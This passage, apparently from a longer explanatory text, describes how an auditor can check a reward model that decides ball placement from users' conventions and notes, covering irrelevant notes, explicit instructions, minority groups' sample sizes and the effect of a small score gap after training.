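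The preference should stay the same when the note is irrelevant. For example, a note that the user likes formal language should not affect where the ball goes. The user's usual convention also should not override an explicit instruction, such as "on the side nearest us".

The reward model also has to be accurate for every group of people who share a convention, whatever their nationality. A reward model that always favours the near side is right for 93% of Germans but wrong for all those who mean the far side. A random sample of 200 Germans would contain only about 15 such people. If the repaired model were right for 90% of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. The auditor should therefore measure people's conventions first and then recruit enough people with each one, excluding anyone whose choices the developer used in training.

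The auditor should also check the size of the score gap. Suppose the reward model scores the far side only 0.1 higher than the near side when the note says "farthest". It passes the test, but if the starting model uses the near side 90% of the time, training with β at 0.1 would still leave the ball on the near side 77% of the time. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the trained model and count where it puts the ball.
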